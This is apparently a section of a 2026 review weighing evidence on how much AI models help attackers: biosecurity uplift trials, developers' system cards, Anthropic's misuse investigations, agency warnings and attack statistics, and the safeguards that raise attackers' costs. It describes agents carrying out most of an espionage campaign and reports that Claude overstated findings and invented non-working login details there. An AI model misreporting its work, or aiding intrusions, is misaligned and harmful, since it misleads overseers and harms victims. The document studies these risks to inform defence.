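*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review, predicts that people with basic university training in biology will benefit more from a model than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth, and scientists from neighbouring fields could use a model to work in an unfamiliar one. The larger gain for the biologists in OpenAI's 2024 test fits this prediction, but OpenAI could not rule out chance.

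The most recent figures on experts come from developers' system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic has run several trials in which biologists write detailed plans and specialists grade them. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that plans written with the model contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A single critical failure could ruin a plan, and nobody produced a complete one.

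In a separate exercise in that card on catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model. According to *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the same card, the model tended to suggest complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones. An expert can partly make up for that weakness, but a novice may not notice it.

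Anthropic became less confident over the following months. When it released Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping people develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, makes the same judgement with "some uncertainty" and says the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

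Anthropic's judgement need not conflict with the Active Site result. It concerns newer models and people with a technical background, whereas the trial studied novices using models that were more than a year old by September 2026. Anthropic also uses its judgement to decide on safeguards, and it is reasonable to adopt those before anyone has proved uplift in a laboratory.

For the November 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to work with the model for up to 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, while reproducing work done with Claude Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. In the biological scenario, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in time without the model.

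The graders estimated that the model let experts do about three weeks of work in two working days, but the estimate doesn't come from comparing them with a group that did the same work without it. The output also had limited value. No report in this exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. It was much better at searching the literature and analysing data, so it may have saved the experts a lot of time on the parts that were not holding them back.

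Evidence from legitimate science suggests the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

Developers' trials are hard to compare because they use different baselines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper. Reflection, which makes Beam, compared its model with a competing model, Kimi K3, rather than with a search engine. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

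MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, has urged the company to run larger human trials, develop new tests with outside organisations and commission independent assessments. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but wants to know what score would have crossed it.

### How reassuring is the laboratory result?

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the trial gave its researchers "some confidence there was not a large effect" in mid-2025, alongside signs of a small one. This is a fair reading, because the pooled analysis makes a fivefold gain on a typical task very unlikely. People who looked only at benchmarks had found such a gain believable. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had argued that models could already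 guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. For the average beginner, the trial is strong evidence that good written guidance was not enough.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, while an attacker would have to find a laboratory and get supplies past any checks that sellers make. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project, so success on each task would not show that a novice could complete the whole project.

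The trial was harder in other respects. Each participant had about 156 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and could not study at home or ask another person for help. A determined attacker could take years and recruit a friend with some training. The average is also a poor guide to how the most talented or persistent people would do, and an attack needs only one of them. Five participants without a model completed the core tasks, so beginners already had some chance before models arrived.

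The age of the models is a stronger objection. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that companies released four new leading models during the trial. He thinks the trial may understate what models can do in practice, because people were still learning to use them and developers had not yet built helpful tools around them. The reanalysis supports him by identifying particular mistakes that newer models avoid, but it does not measure what beginners can do with the better advice. The forecasters expected only a small rise in success with 2026 models, but they predicted this before the reanalysis appeared.

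Automated laboratories could weaken the remaining barrier, the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai that turns requests in ordinary language into experiments and carries them out with machines. Its users need less practical skill because other people have already built theirs into the system. People still had to build and stock the laboratory and deal with some of the breakdowns. Turner notes that the demonstrations do not show that novices could use such a system for dangerous work. The operator of such a laboratory can also refuse a request.

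Whether novices or experts matter more depends on how many of each would attempt an attack and how likely they already are to succeed. Suppose 1,000 novices were willing to try, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and ten experts were willing, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected number of successes would be 0.001 from the novices and 0.01 from the experts. A model that made the novices ten times as likely to succeed would add 0.009 expected successes, slightly less than the 0.01 added by doubling the experts' chances.

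These numbers are invented, and no trial can measure the real ones, but they illustrate why a null result for novices answers only part of the question. A twofold effect on experts could matter as much as a tenfold effect on novices, and it would be harder to detect because a study can recruit far fewer experts. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run than his own. Researchers would have to decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before, and some of that work would itself be dangerous. He wants pilot studies to begin now.

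The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti considers that affordable and proposes a new trial about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks to cover the models released in between. If a trial found a large effect, the developer of a hosted model could tighten its safeguards. He acknowledges that the plan does not work for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

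## What do records of real attacks show?

To find out what criminals and spies have gained from models, researchers have to rely on records kept by AI companies, government agencies and victims. An AI company can read what attackers asked its model to do, but it often can't see whether the attack worked. Victims see the damage but usually can't tell what tools the attacker used.

### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

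*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts. The study leaves out other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail to classify what the person had done. The researchers summarised the activity on each account and matched it to a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

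Most people wanted help preparing an attack. They used 560 of the accounts (67.3 percent) to get Claude's help developing malicious software, and only 54 (6.5 percent) to get its help moving through a network they had already breached.

Someone who never breaches a network has no reason to ask for help with moving around inside it, so this gap doesn't show that models are ten times less useful there. If only 100 of the 832 had breached a network, the 54 would be more than half of those who could have used such help.

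The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught using Claude, so it does not show that two thirds of all attackers write malicious software with AI. It leaves out attackers who used another company's model, an open-weight model or no model at all. And since 80 percent of the people it covers used the programming agent Claude Code, one would expect many requests for software.

The study weakens investigators' old assumption that a wide range of methods is a sign of an experienced, well-funded group. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled people used Claude for about 16 methods on average and the most skilled for about 20. A beginner with a model can now attempt nearly as many methods as an expert, though the figures don't show how many attempts worked.

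### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person seemed to pose, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Because they added these parts instead of multiplying them, an account could score well above zero without a known victim. The score measures how much a case should concern defenders, not whether an attack would succeed.

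The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second six months. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the rise could also be explained by Anthropic getting better at catching serious attackers. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

The timing makes this a serious possibility. Anthropic discovered a major espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, around the middle of the study year, and then improved its systems for detecting cyberattacks. It therefore found some of the accounts in the second half with systems that were better at detecting that kind of attacker.

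Detection would have had to change a great deal in half a year to explain the whole rise. For every 100 low-risk accounts, the sample contained about 50 higher-risk ones in the first half and about 128 in the second. If the real mix of attackers stayed the same, higher-risk accounts must have become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. But an account also needed a detailed record to be included, and an attacker who runs agents for days leaves a much fuller record than one who asks a few questions.

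The scores also depend partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful use. If the company updated them during the year, the same behaviour could have scored higher in February than the previous May. Dividing accounts into low and medium risk may make a small change look larger. The average score was 46.8, and even people who used Claude to move through breached networks averaged only 56.4. If many accounts were close to the dividing line, a general rise of a few points would have moved many of them from low to medium risk.

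Some evidence of a real change does not depend on the scores. The use of Claude to find accounts inside a breached system rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. This fits a shift towards work attackers do after getting in. However, the shift is small, the most common methods hardly changed, and the median number of methods per account was 16 in both halves.

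Attackers probably did get more out of the model in the second half, but how much more is uncertain. In its shorter write-up, Anthropic calls the evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat, which is about right. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but that cannot be inferred from a percentage of selected accounts. An outside team could remove the doubt about scoring by rescoring every account with one fixed version of the classifiers, without knowing the dates, but the doubt about detection would remain.

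### A spying campaign with little human work

The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

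Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, agents worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

If staff time were the only limit, a team that had to do only 10 to 20 percent of the work could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to build the system that directed the agents and check the agents' results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

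The group relied mostly on existing security-testing software, so the model saved labour but did not provide a new way to break in. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without the model. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced, so it could presumably have hired more people instead. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can replace much of an intruder's work, but it does little to show that they led to more successful intrusions.

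The Japan Times (2025) reported a smaller case from the same summer, in which one hacker used Claude Code to steal data from health care, government, emergency and religious organisations, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic concluded that a single user could now operate like a criminal team, although a person was still directing the work in this case.

### One operator, dozens of victims

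By 2026, Anthropic was finding this way of working among every kind of attacker it investigated. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Single operators handled dozens of victims at once, and some breaches took two to three hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

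| Who | What they used Claude for | Speed and staffing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data | People stepped in mainly to adjust the automated work | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Getting in and stealing data | Hours from first access to bulk theft in one case | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider |
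| Two people described as undergraduates in China | Running groups of agents | Two people | About 50 organisations targeted |
| A consultant in Mali | Building a state surveillance system | One person in place of a team of engineers | About 25 million SIM cards monitored |

The case of the two students is the most informative about how much skill attackers need. RAND's tests had suggested that people without much expertise could attack systems using ordinary programming agents. The students, who had no known state backing, targeted about 50 organisations and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. But undergraduates can be skilled programmers, so they may not have been novices.

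Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm that AI made possible, and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This baseline is an informed opinion, not a measurement. ShinyHunters was already known for very large data thefts, and Anthropic notes that criminals searched the internet for easy targets long before they had models.

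The number of victims can also give a misleading picture of AI's effect. The criminals reached about 200 organisations by breaking into a single company that held all their data, and a team without AI would have reached the same 200 that way. The model made the breach quicker and the data easier to collect. The Russian group's 20 or more targets are better evidence of AI's effect on scale, because the group had to work on many of them separately.

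Some attackers also avoided paying for the model. The ShinyHunters suspects stole victims' access keys for AI services, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The keys' owners may have received the bill.

Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". These cases show what attackers have managed to do with a model, but not how often. None of the cyberattacks involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits those models' safeguards for this, but any attackers who used the models without being noticed would not appear in its records.

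### Propaganda, surveillance and biology

Influence campaigns gained much less. Most of those in the September report drew little or no genuine engagement before Anthropic stopped them, which fits OpenAI's finding that cheap fake comments rarely reach anyone. Some might have found an audience if Anthropic had stopped them later.

A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens benefits fully from the labour saved, because surveillance does not need an audience. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a Chinese intelligence office for religious affairs that had needed "many teams of analysts". It now uses an AI assistant to run thousands of investigations a month from a single office. The Malian system ran on models installed on local machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who had built it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's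 head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, thinks governments are still watching the same kinds of people as before, but at lower cost.

Claude also replaced software engineers in six cases involving conventional weapons. In one, a group in Yemen used it to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed. Nobody outside the group knows whether the software was at fault, but a rocket also has to be built and fuelled, which a programming agent can't do.

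The biological cases are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic described five in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company did not assert that they meant any harm. In May 2026, for example, someone asked for help applying for a grant for research at a military institute to give the chikungunya virus new or stronger abilities. Klein told *The New York Times* that Anthropic did not know whether anyone intended to use the work as a weapon.

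Unlike a break-in, a grant application leaves no victim who can confirm that something happened. Military laboratories also do defensive research, and a scientist's request may look the same whether the work is defensive or meant to produce a weapon. The five cases are therefore not a count of attempts to make weapons. They do show that the people asking for the most worrying help may already have training and a laboratory, so trials with novices would not cover them. Anthropic says that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level needed to help meaningfully with such work.

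### What the British and American agencies have seen

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations deal with attacks, whichever model the attackers used. In November 2026, it warned about attacks that use agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). It had seen a rise in these attacks across several sectors since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work.

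The attackers used agent software that security professionals had designed for authorised testing, and combined it with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these agent systems, which was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The NCSC's account is important because Anthropic's records would not include any attack that ran entirely on open-weight models.

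The agency found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but it also described the agent systems as "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because an agent can use familiar tools faster, search more thoroughly and keep going longer than a person. An unprotected system that would have gone unnoticed for years may now be compromised within minutes.

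A cheaper attack can be worthwhile even if it fails more often. Suppose a skilled intruder costs $400 per attempt and succeeds 5 percent of the time, so each breach costs $8,000 on average. With an AI agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds only 1 percent of the time, each breach would cost $1,000. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into would choose the agent, and poorly protected organisations would face many more attempts.

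A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks need not mean a similar rise in attacks overall, because some criminals may have switched from older methods. In September, Chismon, a senior NCSC official, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would grow. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted at the time that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The November warning may mean that the rise has begun. To measure it, the agency would need the total number of attacks and successful breaches before and after September.

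The NCSC also says that current agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, which agrees with Irregular's finding that models had improved little at avoiding detection. Investigators can recognise a clumsy agent more easily than a careful one, so the count probably misses more of the careful ones. The Russian group that Anthropic described was working hard to stay hidden.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reached a similar conclusion four days before the NCSC. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that AI increases the reach and impact of traditional attacks, and that AI agents can now carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. In one example from February 2026, a person with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on poorly protected devices.

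GAO interviewed officials, academics and companies and held a multi-day meeting of experts, so its report is a useful summary of informed opinion. It adds less to the evidence on real attacks because its examples come from industry reporting. If government reports and then news stories repeat the same few company investigations, readers can mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. GAO also found no widely accepted way to evaluate generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities, and experts told it that organisations share too little data.

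### What does "84 percent of ransomware attacks" count?

A much larger number was in the news in October 2026. It concerned ransomware, which is software that criminals use to lock an organisation's data until it pays. The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives 84 percent as a share of attacks, but the article's first sentence says that 84 percent of surveyed victims had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI. The survey came from Semperis (2026), a company that sells security and crisis-response services.

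The share of victims that experienced an AI-assisted attack can be very different from the share of attacks that involved AI. Suppose 100 organisations each suffered four attacks, and 84 of them found that one of the four involved AI. Then 84 percent of victims experienced an AI-assisted attack, but only 84 of 400 attacks, or 21 percent, involved AI.

The survey's denominator also leaves out organisations that stopped the attack. Even if AI played a part in 84 percent of successful attacks, it might have played the same part in 84 percent of failed ones. AI use would then be common among attackers without helping them succeed.

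Saying that criminals exploited AI could mean that an agent ran the whole attack or that a chatbot corrected the spelling in a ransom note, and victims rarely see either. CBS News also reports that 44 percent of victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. In those cases AI was a target rather than the attacker's tool. Only 2.2 percent of complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI. The two figures cover different crimes and victims, but much of the gap probably comes from what people were asked and what they could have noticed.

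Other figures from the security industry have similar problems. Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) describes another survey, from July, but victims don't know how badly the same attackers would have hurt them without AI. Palmer's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026) covers a February report by the security company CrowdStrike that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. The significance of that increase depends on whether AI-enabled attacks started at, say, 2 percent of all attacks or 40 percent.

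Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reports that Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI thinks AI has yet to transform ransomware but expects it to do so in the next year. His view is consistent with the 84 percent figure if most criminals have so far used AI for routine work that doesn't change the attack itself much.

### Can attack statistics show an effect?

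If models make attacks much cheaper, the total number of attacks should eventually rise. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for such a rise around 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They used data from AbuseIPDB, a website where administrators report internet addresses used for malicious activity. The data covered about 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023.

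Their method, interrupted time series analysis, fits a trend to the weeks before an event and checks whether the later weeks depart from it. For week t, the model is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the release, 1 after) + β₃ × (weeks since the release)

where Yₜ is the number of addresses reported that week. β₂ is the sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend afterwards. An error term covers the variation that the model leaves unexplained.

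| Part of the model | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 a week | 3,580,000 to 4,290,000 |
| Earlier trend (β₁) | +14,110 each week | −454 to +28,700 |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +625,000 to +1,610,000 |
| Change in trend after the release (β₃) | −16,670 each week | −35,300 to +1,961 |

The earlier trend had reached about 4.6 million addresses a week by the time of the release, so the jump was about 24 percent, far too large to be ordinary week-to-week variation.

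The later decline of 16,670 a week adds up to about 790,000 over the 47 or so weeks to the end of the data, or roughly 70 percent of the 1.12 million jump. On these estimates, reports ended only about 330,000 a week above the earlier trend. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because 16,670 is small beside 1.12 million, but that comparison counts only one week of the decline. The change in trend is not statistically significant, so the jump may not have faded, but the data are still weak evidence of a lasting increase.

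They also examined 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from another website, Chainabuse. At the beginning of 2021, there were an estimated 529 reports a week. The weekly number jumped by about 722 at the release and then grew faster than before. The increase remained significant when they accounted for the price of Bitcoin, since a higher price might attract more criminals.

Timing alone can't show that ChatGPT caused either jump, because something else that changed at about the same time could have caused it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, leaving many worried customers for scammers to approach. The price of Bitcoin reflects only part of the effect of that bankruptcy. The address data cover only one November and December, so a regular holiday rise would look like an effect of ChatGPT. A change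 in who reports addresses, or in how much of their reporting is automated, could also produce a jump without any change in crime.

The first jump is also oddly sudden. A gradual rise would be more believable, because people needed time to discover ChatGPT and work out how to misuse it. The first version could write text and code but could not connect to other computers by itself. The number of addresses can also differ from the number of attackers, since one person who controls thousands of hijacked machines can generate thousands of reports, and the same address can probably appear in the data many times.

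Luu and Samuel point out that a control series, comparable data that the event should not affect, can help rule out other explanations. But their main model of the addresses includes only time and the release of ChatGPT. Testing false release dates would also help. If the method found large jumps at dates when nothing relevant happened, the jump in November 2022 would be weaker evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

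Criminals began to talk about AI more after ChatGPT's release. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found that mentions of AI rose from an average of 1.4 a month in the 58 months before the release (83 in total) to 29.1 a month in the 35 months after it (1,019 in total). But talk about AI rose almost everywhere in those years, and a forum post doesn't show that anyone committed fraud, or that AI helped if they did.

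Researchers could learn more from events that cut off only some attackers from a model. If a provider blocked one country or had a long outage, researchers could check whether AI-assisted attacks from the affected places fell while attacks elsewhere continued. This test would have worked best in 2023, when most people used a few hosted models. Today an attacker who loses access can switch to a downloaded model, so attacks might continue even if the attackers depend heavily on AI.

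## What pushes an attacker's costs back up?

Most safeguards work by making an attack slower, riskier or less likely to succeed. For example, an attacker who loses access to one model can look for another, but the search takes time and the next model may be weaker. A safeguard is worth having if its effect on attackers lasts and is large compared with the trouble it causes everyone else.

### Safeguards on hosted models

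A refusal stops a user before they have anything to act on. It mainly hinders people who can't do the work themselves, because an expert can still write the code by hand. In RAND's trial of computer attacks, refusals slowed some of the people using AI. In the AI Security Institute's fraud tests, the two models without refusals gave far more ready-to-use material, although they also differed from the rest in other ways. Refusals also hinder legitimate users. In the competition for people defending computer systems, models refused about one authorised request in eight.

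Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. Classifiers scan activity on a hosted model for signs of abuse and flag suspicious accounts for investigators, who can ban them. A banned attacker loses the account and any work that depended on it. This matters little to someone who only wanted a few answers, but a group that built its whole operation around one company's agent may have to rebuild it.

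Attackers are rare among users, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million users are attackers, and a classifier flags 90 percent of the attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flagged account in 100 would belong to an attacker, so the company would have to pay people to review the cases before banning anyone. Every user also gives up some privacy, because a program checks what they write.

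For sensitive work, a provider can ask users to prove who they are and what they do before giving them fuller help. This reduces the harm that refusals do to defenders. It also gives the provider a name for any user who misuses the model, which should deter a fraudster more than a foreign intelligence officer whom the police can't reach. The deterrent effect is hard to measure because people who decide not to apply leave no record. A security company can easily produce the paperwork, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may not be able to, and some legitimate researchers have good reasons to stay anonymous.

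A developer can also give its strongest model to selected defenders first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme enabled defenders to find more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software. The figure counts flaws found rather than repaired, and finding a flaw only protects users once it is repaired.

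Staged release holds back even skilled attackers, but only until they can get a comparable model elsewhere. Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, was such a model, which would make the head start about four months. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Organisations outside the programme had to wait for the restricted model, though they could still benefit from repairs to software that they and its members both used.

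### Protecting the target

Other barriers work the same way whichever model the attacker uses. A software patch removes a flaw from every machine that installs it, so anyone who relied on that flaw, from a novice to a state, has to find another. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on a security benchmark without historical flaws, which gives a rough idea of how much patching helps.

Patching takes defenders time and money, because an organisation has to test each update and may have to take a machine out of use to install it, which is awkward in a hospital or a factory. But delay has become more dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. In the experiments, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases during this gap, for about $1,000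 each. Software makers can reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

Users also have to install updates quickly. After AI agents completed the institute's hardest test network, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

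In biology, the equivalent barrier is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A specialist reviews suspicious orders before the company decides whether to ship them. Screening began as a voluntary practice. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, adopted a common protocol in 2009, and the US government issued guidance in 2010.

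Screening most hinders people without a recognised laboratory. A chatbot can explain a procedure to them but can't supply the material. Making the material harder to get may matter more than limiting advice. In the hypothetical three-stage project from the beginning of this reference, a model that halved the hours of the first stage saved 55 of the 1,111 hours needed per success. A barrier that halved the last stage's chance of success, from 0.2 to 0.1, would add 1,111 hours.

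Screening creates paperwork and delays for legitimate customers. The burden is heaviest for people who study dangerous viruses or develop vaccines against them, because their orders look most like the ones that screening is meant to catch.

### Why open-weight models are outside most of these barriers

Monitoring, bans, identity checks and staged release all require someone to control access to the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. Users can also remove any refusals a published model has. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model AISI has described, did not refuse any of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Each successful attack on the simulated networks cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

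Data filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay in a model after release. Software patches and DNA screening also keep working, because they don't depend on the model.

The safeguards on hosted models therefore delay many attackers only while open-weight models are behind. AISI's December 2026 results suggest that the gap in cybersecurity has broadly held since July, when the institute put it at four to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model released about five months before Kimi's weights. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar estimate using a different measure, Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability. GLM-5.3 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on that index in October.

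If Barry's estimate counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the best hosted models of January or February. Those models came before Claude Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may be somewhat weaker than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

The gap in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months, according to *Open-weight models*, so open models are not steadily catching up.

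These figures also depend on the definition of the gap. *How far behind are open models* measures it as the time between a closed model crossing a performance threshold and an open model crossing the same one. For one threshold that Kimi K2.5 crossed, the delay was around 10 months, even though the model was less than 10 months behind the best closed models when it came out. A defender preparing for a particular ability to spread needs to know the delay for that ability, which may be longer or shorter than the average.

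The most capable open models usually need expensive hardware, but smaller ones later reach similar performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. Someone with a good home computer could therefore have matched the previous year's leading models, at least on the general benchmarks in that comparison, without going through a provider.

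### How falling prices weaken a barrier

While defenders use this delay, models also become cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (September 2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. On a test of PhD-level science, a score of 75 percent cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

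The rate of decline varied widely around the average. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest soon after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

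The table shows how several of these rates would change the cost of a task that takes $1,000 of model use today, about the price of each Firefox attack.

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold (performance levels first reached two years ago) | $213 | $45 |
| 7-fold (slowest rate for games) | $143 | $20 |
| 13-fold (average) | $77 | $6 |
| 19-fold (fastest rate for mathematics) | $53 | $3 |

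This arithmetic holds only if the price of real tasks falls as fast as the price of benchmark scores. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A commenter on their article objected that real work also involves retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected its cost to fall much more slowly. If the $1,000 task also required $500 of human work that never became cheaper, the total would fall from $1,500 to $577 after one year and $506 after two.

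Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in prices comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If investors are subsidizing prices, they could fall more slowly or even rise when that money runs out. This would matter less to an attacker who runs a downloaded model and pays only for computing power.

Falling prices quickly weaken a safeguard that only makes attackers use a model more. When the price of model use falls 13-fold a year, it halves in a little over three months, which would cancel out a safeguard that doubled the amount of use an attacker needed. A safeguard that increased the amount tenfold would be cancelled out in about 11 months. Cheaper models do not reduce the prison sentence for fraud or supply a novice with DNA, so safeguards that make attackers risk prison or obtain physical materials should keep more of their effect as models get cheaper.

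### Should developers publish their strongest models?

AISI warns about the risks of open release but also makes some of the best arguments for it. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model to a particular job and run it without sending data to its developer. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of AISI's own work on how models function internally. Open weights also make independent scrutiny easier. The researcher whose cybersecurity study lost access to an earlier version of a hosted model could have kept using a downloaded copy, and other teams could have repeated the tests on exactly the same model.

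Defenders benefit from open access too. With an open model, a bank can search its own code for flaws without showing that code to an AI company, and a small organisation can search its code without an invitation to a programme like Glasswing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Cisco has released Antares, a group of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

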